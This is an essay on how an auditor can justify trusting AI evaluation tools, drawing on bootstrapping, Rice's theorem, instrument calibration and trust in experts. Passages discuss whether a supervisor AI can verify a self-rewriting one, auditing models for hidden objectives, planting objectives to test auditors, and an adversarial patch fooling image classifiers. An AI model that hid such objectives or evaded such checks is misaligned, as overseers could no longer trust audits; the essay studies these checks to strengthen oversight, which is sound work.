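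Another objection is that a and b themselves need support. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply with the example of a bacterium, Barbara, that may have inherited a trait from her mother. Biologists can find a and b by counting how many daughters have the trait among those whose mothers have it and among those whose mothers lack it. These are statements about what to expect *if* something else is so, which Atkinson and Peijnenburg consider very different from the basic beliefs of traditional foundationalism. Anyone who doubts the figures can give each of them a chain of its own.

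However, the biologists have to recognise the trait and record it correctly, and somebody could ask how they know that they did. The book assumes that there is a real world and that empirical facts can justify claims about probabilities, and it does not try to answer a thorough sceptic. Roche argues in *Foundationalism with infinite regresses of probabilistic support* that the mathematical result does not conflict with foundationalism, and that foundationalists can accommodate endless chains. *Probabilistic Regresses and the Availability Problem for Infinitism* (2014) accepts much of the mathematics but doubts that it explains how an endless series of propositions could serve as anyone's reasons.

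The objection seems to succeed for an auditor. To find a and b for her grader, she has to run it on answers whose correct marks she already knows, and that test will depend on layers of its own. The calculation removes one argument against long chains, but she still has to get a and b from somewhere else.

### A gauge that confirms itself

Reliabilists say that she can rely on the grader without first proving that it is reliable. In the version in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic*, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it and the believer has no reason to doubt it. The believer does not also have to show that the process is reliable, so the regress never starts. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, counts the rise of reliabilism among the last century's most important developments in the theory of knowledge.

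Under reliabilism, the auditor can learn the score from an untested grader if the grader is in fact reliable. Her client will want to know whether it is, and reliabilism seems to make that question much too easy to answer, as Jonathan Vogel showed in 2000 with the story of a driver called Roxanne.

Roxanne's fuel gauge is reliable, but she has never checked it and has no other way to find out how much fuel she has. On Monday the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She then compares this belief with the reading and concludes that the gauge was right this time. She does the same on Tuesday, when it reads "¼". After ten days she has counted ten correct readings out of ten, and she infers that the gauge is reliable.

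Something has clearly gone wrong, although each step looks acceptable to a reliabilist. She formed her belief about the tank through a reliable process and her belief about the reading by sight, and the rest is simple inference. Stewart Cohen raised the same difficulty for any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable.

The auditor would repeat Roxanne's mistake if she asked an AI grader to mark 1,000 answers, asked it whether its marks were correct, and reported that it had made no errors.

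Philosophers disagree about which step to reject. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, objects to "no-lose" investigations, which can support a claim but could never count against it. Roxanne's record would have been perfect however bad her gauge was. Barnett thinks the mistake comes earlier. In his view, nobody may appeal to a questionable source on *any* subject, so Roxanne was not entitled to use the gauge even to find out how much fuel she had. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, defend reliabilism by arguing that fairly modest restrictions on this kind of reasoning are enough to block the argument.

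Under Barnett's rule, an auditor could learn nothing from a tool until she had tested it. Titelbaum's rule is easier to follow, and a simple calculation supports it. Suppose Roxanne initially thinks her gauge is as likely to be broken as to work. Comparing the gauge with itself ten times leaves the chance that it works at 50%, because a broken gauge would also agree with itself every time. Suppose she then checks the gauge against a dipstick on three separate days. A working gauge would agree with the dipstick every time, and a broken one perhaps one time in four. After three agreements, the odds are 64 to 1 that the gauge works, or about 98%.

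This does not make every self-test useless. If a kitchen scale shows 30 grams with nothing on it, the cook has learned that it is wrong. A self-test is worth something to the extent that a faulty tool would fail it. The auditor should therefore ask of each check on her list what the result would have been if the tool had been broken. When the result would have been the same, she can cross the check out. She can give her grader a dipstick test by mixing in fifty answers that she has already marked herself. (Sometimes an instrument gives the only view of its object and no dipstick exists, which leads to a problem that sociologists call the experimenters' regress.)

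Roxanne has to see the dipstick, and she may wonder whether her eyesight is reliable. To check what she saw, she would have to look again, touch the dipstick, or ask somebody and listen to the answer, all of which rely on perception. William Alston argued in 1986 that no one can show that sense perception is reliable without using premises that come from perception, and he called this epistemic circularity. He thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion, as long as perception is in fact reliable. But he granted that it could not settle whether to trust perception in the first place, because a crystal-ball gazer could use the ball in the same way to confirm that the ball is reliable.

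His distinction is useful for deciding when to accept a circular justification. People have to rely on their senses, and everyone who disputes the auditor's verdict will be relying on theirs too. But no particular grading program is indispensable, so she has no excuse for using a program's own output as evidence that it is reliable.

### Leaving some things undoubted

Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested another place to stop the list in notes he wrote shortly before his death in 1951, published as *On Certainty* in 1969. He thought that people can doubt and test some things only because they do not doubt others, as a door can turn only if its hinges stay in place. A chemist doing an experiment does not doubt that her apparatus exists. If she did, she would have no reason to trust its readings and could learn nothing from the experiment.

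On this view, the auditor can leave many things off her list, such as the existence of the computer and the general reliability of her memory over the last few seconds. Doubting them would not make the audit more careful, because any check she could run would depend on them too.

One objection is that people can be wrong about things they don't doubt. Wittgenstein gave the example that everyone around him believed nobody could get to the moon. Astronauts landed there the year the book came out. Similarly, an auditor who had worked with a company for years might come to treat its honesty as a hinge and never think to write it down.

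A sensible rule might be to omit an assumption only if every side of the dispute also relies on it. The list could then omit that computers exist and that 900 is 90% of 1,000, because the company and its harshest critic both assume these things. It would have to include the assumption that the company tested the model it sells, because the two do not share it.

### Whether anyone can verify the verifier

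All these answers let the auditor stop somewhere, but a recent mathematical argument seems to show that for advanced AI she never can. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) claims that undecidability is an obstacle at every level of the question "who verifies the verifier?" A type of question is undecidable if no single program can give the right yes-or-no answer in every case.

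The argument builds on a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties that depend only on what a program does, and that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no program can decide for *every* program whether it has such a property. One such property is safety, in the sense of never giving a harmful output.

The proof uses an earlier result by Alan Turing, that no program can decide for every program and input whether the program will eventually halt or run for ever. Suppose that somebody had a perfect safety checker. It could then solve Turing's problem as follows:

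1. Take any program M and any input w, and a program Q that is known to be unsafe.
2. Write a new program N that first runs M on w, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like Q.
3. If M halts on w, N goes on to behave like Q, so it is unsafe.
4. If M never halts on w, N never outputs anything, so it is safe.
5. Give N to the safety checker. If the checker reports that N is unsafe, M halts on w, and if it reports that N is safe, M does not.

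Since no program can answer the halting question in every case, the perfect safety checker can't exist.

Gumbau Mezquita extends this to AI systems that rewrite their own code. Under certain conditions, no program can decide for every such system whether its next change will preserve its safety. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a second AI could adequately supervise the first only if it were just as general, and assumes that this supervisor also rewrites itself. The same theorem then applies to the supervisor and to every further supervisor added above it.

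The mathematics does not apply to the claim that the model scored 90%, which concerns 1,000 answers it has already given. It is also weaker than it seems against larger claims, because Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs but leaves open the possibility of verifying a particular one. Anyone who can read code can see that a program whose only instruction is "print 5 and stop" will never print a threat. The table of twelve sums verified a "never" claim about the exclusive-or network. Gumbau Mezquita grants that any single, fixed, finite system can be certified by searching through all its possibilities.

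A language model with fixed weights and limits on the length of its prompts and answers is a finite system in this sense. The auditor can't search through all its possibilities because there are too many, 10⁵⁰⁰ even for fairly short prompts. This is a serious obstacle, but it differs from undecidability, and a better method than trying every prompt might get around it. Gumbau Mezquita shows, however, that in the worst case the search is also very hard to shorten.

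Engineers can also choose to build only programs that they can check. If a programming language gives every loop a fixed number of rounds, every program in it halts, so nobody needs to solve the halting problem. Another approach is proof-carrying code, in which a program must come with a proof that it is safe, and a checker refuses to run it if the proof fails. The checker only has to follow the steps of a proof that someone else has found, rather than decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. As Gumbau Mezquita points out, the checker will reject some safe programs because their proofs are missing or too long. For many purposes, this drawback is acceptable.

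The claim that a supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises is the weakest part of the argument. Gumbau Mezquita reasons that a weaker supervisor would look at only a limited set of inputs, and the system could misbehave on the rest. This is true of a supervisor that only watches outputs. But one that checks a proof can cover every input at once, just as four inequalities were enough to show that no single unit, out of infinitely many, computes exclusive-or. A proof checker can be far simpler than the program the proof is about, and it does not need to rewrite itself. So the tower can end in a small, fixed program that a person can read. Engineers who want to reduce what they have to trust often aim for this.

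The argument still holds for systems that rewrite themselves without restriction. No general method can guarantee that they will stay safe, and a certificate for one version does not cover the next. An auditor who verifies something about a model should therefore name the exact weights file she examined, and her client should treat the verdict as out of date once the company changes that file.

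## Testing an instrument that gives the only view of its object

Roxanne could check her fuel gauge against a dipstick, but often there is no second way to measure something. If a program reports which concepts an AI model is using, an auditor can't check the report by looking at the concepts directly, because she would need another, similar program to see them. Astronomers, biologists and thermometer makers faced this problem long before she did. The most obvious remedy is calibration, which means testing an instrument on cases whose answers people already know by other means.

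### Galileo's telescope

In *The Sidereal Messenger* (1610), Galileo Galilei explains how to check the magnifying power of a telescope. The observer fixes two paper squares to a wall, one twenty times as wide as the other, then looks at the small square through the telescope with one eye and at the large one with the other eye unaided. If the telescope magnifies twenty times, the squares will look the same size.

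Other tests on earth went just as well. In 1609 Venetian senators climbed bell towers with the telescope and saw ships two hours before anyone could see them with the naked eye. They could check these sightings by waiting for the ships to come in. Paul Feyerabend's *Against Method* (1975) quotes a professor who attended a demonstration on a hill in Rome in 1611. The guests counted the windows of a palace sixteen Italian miles away and read an inscription from two miles away, including the full stops between the letters.

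In April 1610 Galileo took his telescope to the house of the astronomer Giovanni Magini in Bologna and showed it to more than twenty scholars. One of them, Martin Horky, tested it for two days and nights. He wrote to Johannes Kepler that it worked wonderfully on objects on Earth, but "in the heavens it deceives one", because some stars appeared double. Horky was hardly impartial. According to the biographical page *Martin Horky*, he later published a pamphlet claiming that the spots near Jupiter served only Galileo's lust for money, and Magini threw him out of the house. But Magini too reported that nobody had seen Jupiter's moons distinctly.

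According to Feyerabend, the telescope's success with palaces did not settle whether it could be trusted on the sky. Most scholars thought that the heavens were made of different matter and obeyed different laws, so light from a star might not behave like light from a window. People also knew what buildings looked like up close, so they could ignore the coloured fringes and distortions that the lenses added, but nobody had seen a star up close. The telescope also seemed to work differently on stars. Galileo admitted that an instrument which magnified other objects a hundred times would barely magnify a star four or five times. He explained that the telescope removed the glare that makes stars look large, but a critic could easily have taken this as an excuse for a fault. One of his drawings of the moon even shows a round feature large enough to see with the naked eye, but no such feature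 is visible.

People were able to check what the telescope showed in the sky more than Feyerabend allows. He concludes that Galileo had no independent reason to trust it there, and trusted it because what it showed agreed with Copernicus. But when Kepler borrowed a telescope later in 1610, he had each observer draw in chalk what he saw before looking at the others' drawings, and they agreed on three of the four moons. Galileo offered ten thousand scudi to anyone who could build a telescope that produced moons around one planet and not around the others. Neither man could calibrate the telescope against a known answer, so they considered what a faulty one would have shown. A flaw in the lenses might well put spots beside a bright object, but it is hard to see why it would put them only beside Jupiter, or make them circle it on a regular timetable.

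### A grid of known shape

A blood cell is too small to check with the naked eye, but people can test a microscope on a tiny object made to a shape they have chosen. *Microscopes*, a chapter of Ian Hacking's 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, describes the metal grids on which biologists mount their specimens. Someone draws a large grid in ink, with a letter in each square. The manufacturer shrinks the drawing photographically and deposits metal on it, producing a disc that is barely visible. Under almost any kind of microscope, the disc shows the squares and letters of the original drawing. Hacking argued, first in 1981, that anyone who denies the disc has this shape would have to believe in a conspiracy of thirteen unrelated processes (the shrinking and twelve kinds of microscope).

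The philosopher Bas van Fraassen replied that this argument assumes what it sets out to show. We know the disc is a grid only if the shrinking worked, and the evidence that it worked comes from microscopes. Hacking grants the last point, since he says we know the manufacturing is reliable because we can check the results with a microscope.

The circle is less damaging than Roxanne's, however. If the microscope produced false detail, there would be no reason to expect a letter P in exactly the square where someone had drawn one, so the test could easily have failed. The test supports only a fairly narrow conclusion, though. A metal grid is hard, flat and opaque, whereas most living tissue is transparent, and biologists often have to stain it with poisonous dyes before they can see anything. The grid test doesn't show that a structure in a stained cell was there before the dye.

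### Two microscopes and one blood platelet

Hacking saw biologists deal with this problem during his first experience of a laboratory. Blood platelets show small dark dots, called dense bodies, under a low-powered electron microscope. The dots might have had some function in the blood, or the microscope might have produced them. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were artifacts, features that come from the instrument or the preparation rather than the specimen.

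Skaer mounted slices of platelet on lettered grids and photographed them with an electron microscope. He then treated the slices with a fluorescent stain and photographed them again with a light microscope, using the letters to find the same spot. The dots appeared in the same arrangement, and within five minutes of examining the pictures, Skaer knew he had been wrong. The electron microscope formed its image from electrons passing through the slice, while the light microscope used light that the stain gave off, and these processes have almost nothing in common.

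A rough calculation shows why he didn't need longer. Suppose a slice has 100 places where a dot could appear and each picture shows six dots. There are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six places out of 100, so two unrelated patterns would match exactly about once in 1.2 billion tries.

This rules out a coincidence between two separate faults, but not a single fault that affects both pictures. Both microscopes were used on prepared slices, so if the preparation had created the dots, both would have shown them. Something like this happened with bacteria. From the 1950s, biologists using electron microscopes described pouches in the cell membrane, named them mesosomes, and published theories about their function. In the 1970s, others froze the bacteria quickly instead of preserving them with chemicals, and the pouches largely disappeared. Most biologists now think the chemicals produced the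 pouches.

An auditor who compares two tools should therefore trace their inputs back to any source they share. If both start from the same faulty recording of the model's internal numbers, their agreement can't reveal the fault.

This kind of comparison requires little theory. Skaer, for example, didn't have to know what dense bodies were. Hacking also describes a microscope that produced pictures of large molecules. Its users first understood the pictures as shadows, but later learned that they came from diffraction, the bending of waves around an object. They kept accepting the pictures even though they had been wrong about how the microscope worked, and Hacking thinks this was reasonable.

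### Thermometers without a standard

Sometimes instruments disagree and nobody knows which is right. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) tells how this happened with thermometers. To make one, an eighteenth-century craftsman marked the level of the liquid in freezing water as 0 and in boiling water as 100, and divided the distance between the marks into equal steps. If V is the liquid's volume, and V₀ and V₁₀₀ are its volumes at the two marks, the reading is

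T = 100 × (V − V₀) / (V₁₀₀ − V₀)

A thermometer with evenly spaced marks gives the true temperature only if its liquid expands evenly as it warms. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads about 44 and one filled with water about 26, so at most one of these liquids expands evenly. To find out which one does, the maker would have to compare each liquid's volume with the temperature, and he would need a thermometer he already knew to be right.

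In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without an independent measure of temperature. He required only comparability, meaning that thermometers of the same type should agree with each other even when their makers varied details that should not matter. Mercury thermometers failed this test because different kinds of glass expand by different amounts when heated. Two that agreed at 0 and 100°C could differ by several degrees above 300°C, depending on their glass. Air thermometers did much better, and they continued to agree closely when Regnault changed the density of the air.

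Comparability can show that a type of instrument is unreliable, but not that it is correct, since a thousand copies of a faulty program will agree perfectly. Regnault knew this and did not claim that air thermometers gave true temperatures. Still, his test is useful to an auditor and takes little effort. If a tool for reading a model gives incompatible answers when she runs it from two random starting points, she knows that at least one answer is wrong, even if she has no idea what the right one is.

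Chang thinks that Regnault's work was one step in a longer process he calls epistemic iteration. People began with their own sense of hot and cold. They accepted the first crude instruments because these mostly agreed with that sense, and then used the instruments to correct it. For example, lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water and warm to one that has just been in cold water. The instrument shows a single level, and people decided to trust it over their hands. They used each standard to build a better one, which then let them find some of the earlier standard's errors. This helps with the regress of trust, because the first standard only has to be good enough to start from. But the process took thermometer makers a couple of centuries, and an auditor may have only a few weeks.

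### Seeing an object or making an image

These tests leave open whether anyone ever sees what is inside an opaque system. Hacking thinks we see *with* a microscope when its image is a good map of the interactions between the specimen and the light, electrons or sound that illuminates it. Once the user has learned to disregard the artifacts, a good map has the same spatial relationships as the specimen. He adds that people learn to see this way by handling things as well as looking. A biologist who injects fluid into one part of a cell, and watches the needle go through the cell wall, is more certain that the part exists than someone who has only looked at it.

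Van Fraassen counts something as observable only if a person could observe it without instruments. He accepts that we see Jupiter's moons through a telescope, because an astronaut could go there and look. Nobody could shrink to the size of a single-celled animal, so he denies that we see one through a microscope. He later compared the microscope to a device that makes new images everyone can see, as rain and sunlight make a rainbow. He thought scientists should try to account for the images but need not believe that an object lies behind them. He also thought it unremarkable that different microscopes agree, because their makers keep the features that persist from one instrument to another and discard the rest as artifacts.

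That last argument has some force against instruments that people have adjusted to match, but less against Skaer, who expected his two sets of pictures to differ.

Hacking reports van Fraassen's comparison between a jet's vapour trail and the similar track an electron leaves in a cloud chamber. Someone who doubts the jet is there can look ahead of the trail or wait for the jet to land, but nobody will ever see the electron itself. Some readings from an auditor's tool are like the vapour trail. If the tool indicates that the model is about to answer in French, she can wait for the answer. A reading that the model has an objective which has never affected its output is more like the electron's track, because she has no output to check it against.

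If the auditor agrees with Hacking, she will compare tools that work in different ways and alter the part of the model that they point to. Once the part has passed enough of these tests, she will report that the model contains it. If she agrees with van Fraassen, she will treat the tool as a source of displays and test whether they predict anything she can observe. She will report, for example, that when the display shows a certain pattern, the model's next answer is false nine times out of ten. This second report claims less and is easier for her client to check, but it gives the client little guidance if the model meets a kind of input for which nobody has compared the display with the answers. An auditor who agrees with Hacking at least has a reason to expect the same part to operate there.

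### N-rays and gravitational waves

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new form of radiation, which he called N-rays after his university at Nancy. The rays supposedly made a faint spark or a glowing screen slightly brighter. Dozens of other scientists reported seeing the effect, and Blondlot claimed to measure how an aluminium prism spread the rays into a spectrum.

The American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory in 1904. During one of the experiments, which took place in the dark, he secretly removed the prism. The experimenters went on measuring the spectrum as before, although without the prism nothing could produce one. Wood published an account in *Nature*, and belief in N-rays soon collapsed outside France.

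Blondlot's real detector was an observer who judged tiny changes in brightness by eye and knew what change to expect. Adding similar observers did not help, because they shared the expectation. Wood arranged a case in which the correct result was nothing and kept this from the observer. He could do this without a theory of N-rays or a better detector.

In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland reported that he had detected gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. His detectors were aluminium bars, each weighing more than a tonne, with sensors to pick up their vibrations. Two of them, about 1,000 kilometres apart, seemed to respond at the same moment more often than chance would explain. Other physicists built similar detectors and found no waves.

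The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed many of the physicists in the dispute over detecting gravitational waves and argued that the evidence alone could not settle it. Anyone who builds a powerful laser can tell that it works, because it burns through things. But nobody in 1970 knew what a working gravitational-wave detector should show. A good detector would find strong waves only if they were reaching the earth, so physicists had to know whether the waves were there before they could recognise a good detector, and they needed a good detector to find out. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. He thought scientists escape it by negotiation, in which reputation and persuasion matter as well as data.

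Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied in 1994 that Weber's critics had ordinary scientific reasons for rejecting his results. They fed pulses of known energy into their bars and showed that their detectors could find them. Their method of analysis found these pulses much more reliably than Weber's did. Some also tried Weber's method on their own data and still found no waves. Weber had also mistakenly reported simultaneous signals in his own detector and one in Rochester, New York. The two laboratories had recorded the time differently, and the signals were about four hours apart.

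Collins could answer that the pulses were only stand-ins. To accept them as a test, the physicists had to assume that a real gravitational wave would affect a bar in much the same way, and Weber suggested that it might not. The palace and the star raised the same problem. Franklin seems right that the critics had good reasons, and Collins seems right that calibration alone did not compel Weber to agree. But people could discover the timing mistake without first knowing what gravitational waves are like, because a method that finds simultaneous signals in records made four hours apart is producing them itself. Wood's prism also let people discover a faulty procedure without first knowing the truth about its object.

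Later physicists made a routine of such tests. In 2010 a few members of the team behind LIGO, a far more sensitive detector, secretly added a false signal to its data. Their colleagues found it and prepared a paper on it before anyone told them. When LIGO detected a real wave in 2015, the team already knew that their methods could find one of roughly that shape. (Researchers who plant objectives in AI models to see whether auditors can find them are doing something similar.)

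### A picture of a black hole

The Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes on different continents, combines several of these methods. In 2019 it produced the first picture of a black hole's shadow, at the centre of the galaxy M87. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019) explains how the network's researchers tried to make sure that they had not simply drawn what they expected.

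Software computed the picture of M87 from many measurements made by pairs of telescopes. Each pair measures how strongly the source matches a pattern of stripes with a certain width and direction. Seven telescopes could observe M87, which makes at most 21 pairs at any moment. The earth's rotation changes the stripes and adds more measurements, but large gaps remain, and very different images fit the same data. The software needs assumptions to choose among them, such as that brightness is never negative and that the image is fairly smooth.

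Each station also adds an unknown error of its own, partly because of the air above it. One quantity the telescopes measure is the phase, which records where the stripes lie. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the errors at three stations, the measured phases m and the true phases t are related as follows, leaving aside random noise:

- m₁₂ = t₁₂ + e₁ − e₂
- m₂₃ = t₂₃ + e₂ − e₃
- m₃₁ = t₃₁ + e₃ − e₁

When the astronomers add the three lines, every error appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. This leaves m₁₂ + m₂₃ + m₃₁ = t₁₂ + t₂₃ + t₃₁, which gives them a fact about the black hole that these errors can't affect, though they never learn how large the errors were. Similarly, a cook whose scale is off by an unknown but constant amount can weigh the empty bowl and subtract that reading from the reading for the full one.

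The collaboration first dealt with the gaps by dividing its imaging experts into four teams and forbidding them to discuss their work with one another. All four produced a ring. Separating the teams protected well against copying, but they had the same data and knew that theory predicted a ring, so a shared expectation could still explain their agreement.

In the second stage the astronomers relied less on judgement. They made artificial data from images they had chosen, ran them through three imaging programs with a great many settings, and kept the settings that recovered the original images best. Doboszewski and Elder list a ring, a crescent, a disk and a pair of blobs among the test images. The disk has no hole, so settings that made a ring out of everything would have done badly on it. With the settings they kept, the real data again gave a ring, about 40 microarcseconds across and brighter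 in the south.

A Japanese group reanalysed the data in 2022 and argued that the gaps had created the ring. The collaboration rejected this, and several other outside groups found a ring. The collaboration's next observations of M87, from 2018, used an additional telescope in Greenland and showed a ring of the same size. Because the new data has different gaps, it is probably better evidence for the ring than any number of further analyses of the old data.

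The black hole at the centre of our own galaxy was harder to image because its appearance changes within an hour. *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results. III* (2023) records that the blind teams were not comfortable submitting a single image, so the organisers let each team submit three. Most of the images that fitted the data showed a ring, but some did not. The bright spots on the ring moved when the astronomers changed the method, and the astronomers treated these spots as artifacts.

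### When the new case is different

Doboszewski and Elder set conditions for trusting imaging programs based on machine learning. The training examples should cover a wide range of possibilities, and the astronomers should keep track of any bias that their choices introduce. They can then test the program against established results in areas already explored. In new areas, its results should also agree with those of independent methods.

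Volunteers marked asteroid trails in part of the Hubble space telescope's photo archive, and a neural network learned from their marks and searched the rest. It proposed 2,487 new trails, and scientists confirmed 1,701 of them by looking at the images. Nobody had to know how the network recognised a trail, and its mistakes did little harm, because a person could check each result.

PRIMO, a program that made a sharper picture of the M87 black hole from the 2017 data, is harder to check. It learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes which fine details tend to accompany which coarse ones, and uses this to add detail too fine for the telescopes to detect. Doboszewski and Elder advise against drawing conclusions from the added detail, because nothing independent can confirm it. PRIMO also takes its range of masses partly from the 2019 result, so its agreement with that result is weaker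 evidence than it seems. For the black hole in our own galaxy, no single simulation of the standard type passes all eleven of the collaboration's observational tests, so a program trained only on such simulations could add convincing but wrong detail.

A neural network estimated how much matter a simulated universe contained, to within about 10%, from the properties of a single galaxy. It could do this for galaxies from the set of simulations it was trained on, but it failed on galaxies from another set, which other scientists had built to represent the same universe. It also failed when it was trained on the second set and tested on the first. Nobody knows exactly what it had learned. Testing it only on galaxies from the set it was trained on would have missed the problem.

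Calibration carries over to a new case only if that case resembles the known ones in the respects that affect the instrument. Calibration can't establish this resemblance, so the auditor has to argue for it separately, and with an opaque tool she may not know which respects matter. She can at least choose known cases that differ as much as possible, calibrate the tool on some, and test it on the rest. If it fails on the test cases, she has little reason to trust it on a model for which nobody knows the answer.

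## Deciding which experts and auditors to rely on

An auditor who can't test a tool herself can ask a specialist whether it works, but then she has to judge the specialist. The client who reads her report has to judge her in turn. Checking the work would settle the matter, but the auditor and the client both sought help because they couldn't do that themselves.

### Hume and Reid on testimony

Two eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers disagreed about whether people need a reason to believe what others tell them. David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that they do, because testimony has only the authority that experience gives it. In his view, people believe witnesses because they have found that reports usually match the facts, just as they expect rain from dark clouds. They also learn from experience to be suspicious when, for example, witnesses contradict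 each other, are few, or have a stake in what they say.

Thomas Reid took the opposite view in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). He thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. On this view, testimony is credible by default but can lose that credibility. Reid pointed out that small children believe almost everything they are told, and that experience makes them more careful. If belief in testimony came from experience, they would believe the least, because they have the least experience.

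C. A. J. Coady objected in 1992 that nobody has made the observations Hume's view requires. Most people have checked only a tiny share of the reports they accept against the facts. If "experience" means humanity's experience as a whole, each person knows about it mainly from what others have told her, so the argument is circular. Reid's argument explains how people come to believe each other but doesn't show that they are right to. Elizabeth Fricker argued in 1994 that a default right to believe what others say would license gullibility, and that listeners should always watch for signs of insincerity or incompetence.

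The auditor can follow Reid and by default trust most of what she hears in a working day. She would get very little done if she asked for an engineer's record of accuracy before believing him about which machine holds the weights. But when the company tells her that its model has no hidden objective, its interest in the answer is enough to remove that default trust, and Reid could accept this. She then has to ask, as Hume would, how often people in the company's position have been right about such claims.

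### Knowledge that no one person can justify

She may not be able to answer that question even for her own team. The philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for all of it. He thought we could say either that each physicist knows the result, even though other people hold much of the evidence for it, or that only the group knows it. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, credits Hardwig's 1985 work with starting the current debate about trust in science. In 1991 Hardwig called the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

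Auditors often rely on one another too. One person records the model's internal numbers, another writes the grading program, and a third interviews the company's staff. The lead auditor signs a verdict that depends on all three, and she may lack the skill to check any of their work.

One objection to Hardwig is that she does have evidence for the verdict, because she has evidence that her colleagues are competent and honest. She would then have ordinary knowledge from testimony. This seems partly right, but much of her evidence about her colleagues will also come from other people, such as their former employers. That evidence also gives her a reason to think that good evidence for the verdict exists, but doesn't show her what it is. She could know that the verdict is true and still be unable to explain it, like the people in Hills's cases who have only heard about a mechanism.

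Michael Blais objected in 1987 that scientists don't need to assume much about each other's character, because researchers who cheat risk being exposed and losing their collaborators, which makes honesty in their interest. Hardwig answered that the people who catch cheats must be honest too, and someone has to take that on trust. Fear of exposure also deters cheating only where someone is likely to repeat the work, and few people are likely to repeat a confidential audit.

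If only the group as a whole knows that a finding is correct, a client has no single knower to cross-examine. If the person who wrote the grading program has left, the remaining members may be unable to answer a question about it. The lead auditor can reduce this problem by putting a name beside each finding and stating who else, if anyone, checked it.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) examines what a layperson can do when two experts disagree and she can't follow the technical argument. It identifies five kinds of evidence she might have, each of which can be abused without becoming completely useless.

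| Evidence | How someone can game it | What a layperson can still use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The experts' arguments | Rehearse a fluent, confident performance | Whether an expert answers a specific objection or avoids it |
| Agreement of other experts | Recruit people who repeat a single source | Agreement between people who worked separately |
| Credentials and other experts' appraisals | Set up a body that certifies its friends | Certificates from bodies that sometimes refuse or withdraw them |
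| Interests and biases | Hide payments or route them through others | Contracts, fees, shareholdings and former employers |
| Track record | Publish only the successes | Findings recorded before anyone knew the answer |

Goldman thought that a layperson could learn something from a debate without understanding the technical claims. If one expert keeps rebutting the other's points and gets no reply, this is some sign that he knows more. But it could also mean that he has had more practice at debating. Performance in debate is probably the weakest of the five kinds of evidence for anyone choosing an auditor, because firms can have full-time salespeople who are practiced at arguing for them.

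The number of experts who agree matters only if they don't all depend on the same source. Suppose a client thinks that a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and that an auditor would pass 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. One pass makes the odds 3 to 1 that the model is safe, or 75%. A pass from a second, equally good auditor who works separately triples the odds again, to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the second auditor always repeats the first one's verdict, her pass adds no information, and the probability stays at 75%. If she copies half the time and otherwise judges for herself, it rises to about 81%. A client with several favourable reports should therefore ask whether the auditors used the same data or read one another's drafts.

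An expert with an interest in the outcome may still be right, and a company's critics have interests too. Payment mainly suggests which way an expert is likely to err. If an auditor paid by a company clears its model, anyone relying on her verdict should discount it somewhat, but if she reports a serious fault, her report is more convincing because the company paid her.

Goldman thought that track records might be the layperson's best evidence about which experts to trust. A layperson can sometimes tell whether an expert was right, because some technical claims become easy to check later. For example, someone who knows no astronomy can see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer predicted.

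A track record is only useful if it is complete. A swindler can send 1,024 people a prediction about a share's price next week, telling half that it will rise and half that it will fall. He writes again only to those who got the correct prediction, and divides them in the same way. After ten weeks, one person has seen ten correct predictions and may be ready to trust him with her savings. An auditing firm could mislead a client in much the same way by choosing which of its past cases to describe, even if it told the truth about each one.

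An eclipse can confirm an astronomer's prediction, but there may never be a similar event to confirm a claim about a model's hidden objective. A client could instead test an auditing firm by asking it to examine a few models that other researchers have prepared, some with a planted objective and some without. The firm would commit to its answers before learning which are which. The test includes models without a planted objective because otherwise a firm that reported one every time would get a perfect score.

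### Tools that nobody can answer for

Auditors increasingly depend on AI tools as well as people. Koskinen argues that this leaves a gap in the usual account of how scientists can depend on one another. Koskinen starts by distinguishing trusting people from relying on things. Scientists often depend on work they lack the expertise to check. Many philosophers think this is acceptable only because scientists can trust the colleagues who did the work and science has ways of holding those colleagues to account.

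Relying on an instrument involves trusting the people who made it. Someone who crosses a bridge trusts the engineers rather than the bridge, and a biologist who doesn't understand her microscope trusts the people who designed it. But many AI applications are essentially opaque, in Humphreys's sense, even to their developers. Koskinen argues that nobody understands such a tool well enough to take full responsibility for how it works, so the scientist's reliance on it is blind.

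Koskinen gives the example of a small printed patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed in 2018. It looks to people like a jumble of colours, but when they placed it in a scene, image classifiers labelled the picture a toaster, whatever else was in it. It is not entirely clear why this works. The classifiers' developers could regret the error, but they could not have explained beforehand how the classifiers would treat such a patch.

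Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism suggests that thorough tests and a good record are enough to justify relying on an opaque program. Koskinen accepts that this describes how scientists use such programs, but objects that it leaves out responsibility.

Other philosophers treat the scientist and her instruments as parts of a larger system. Ronald Giere described the Hubble telescope this way, but insisted that only the people in the system were responsible for anything. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard would count a person and an instrument as a single agent if the person can monitor the instrument. Koskinen thinks both views fit the usual account of trust but can't accommodate opaque AI, because no one can do the required monitoring. Andy Clark's view could accommodate opaque AI because it doesn't require continual monitoring, but Koskinen thinks it would then no longer fit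 the account of trust.

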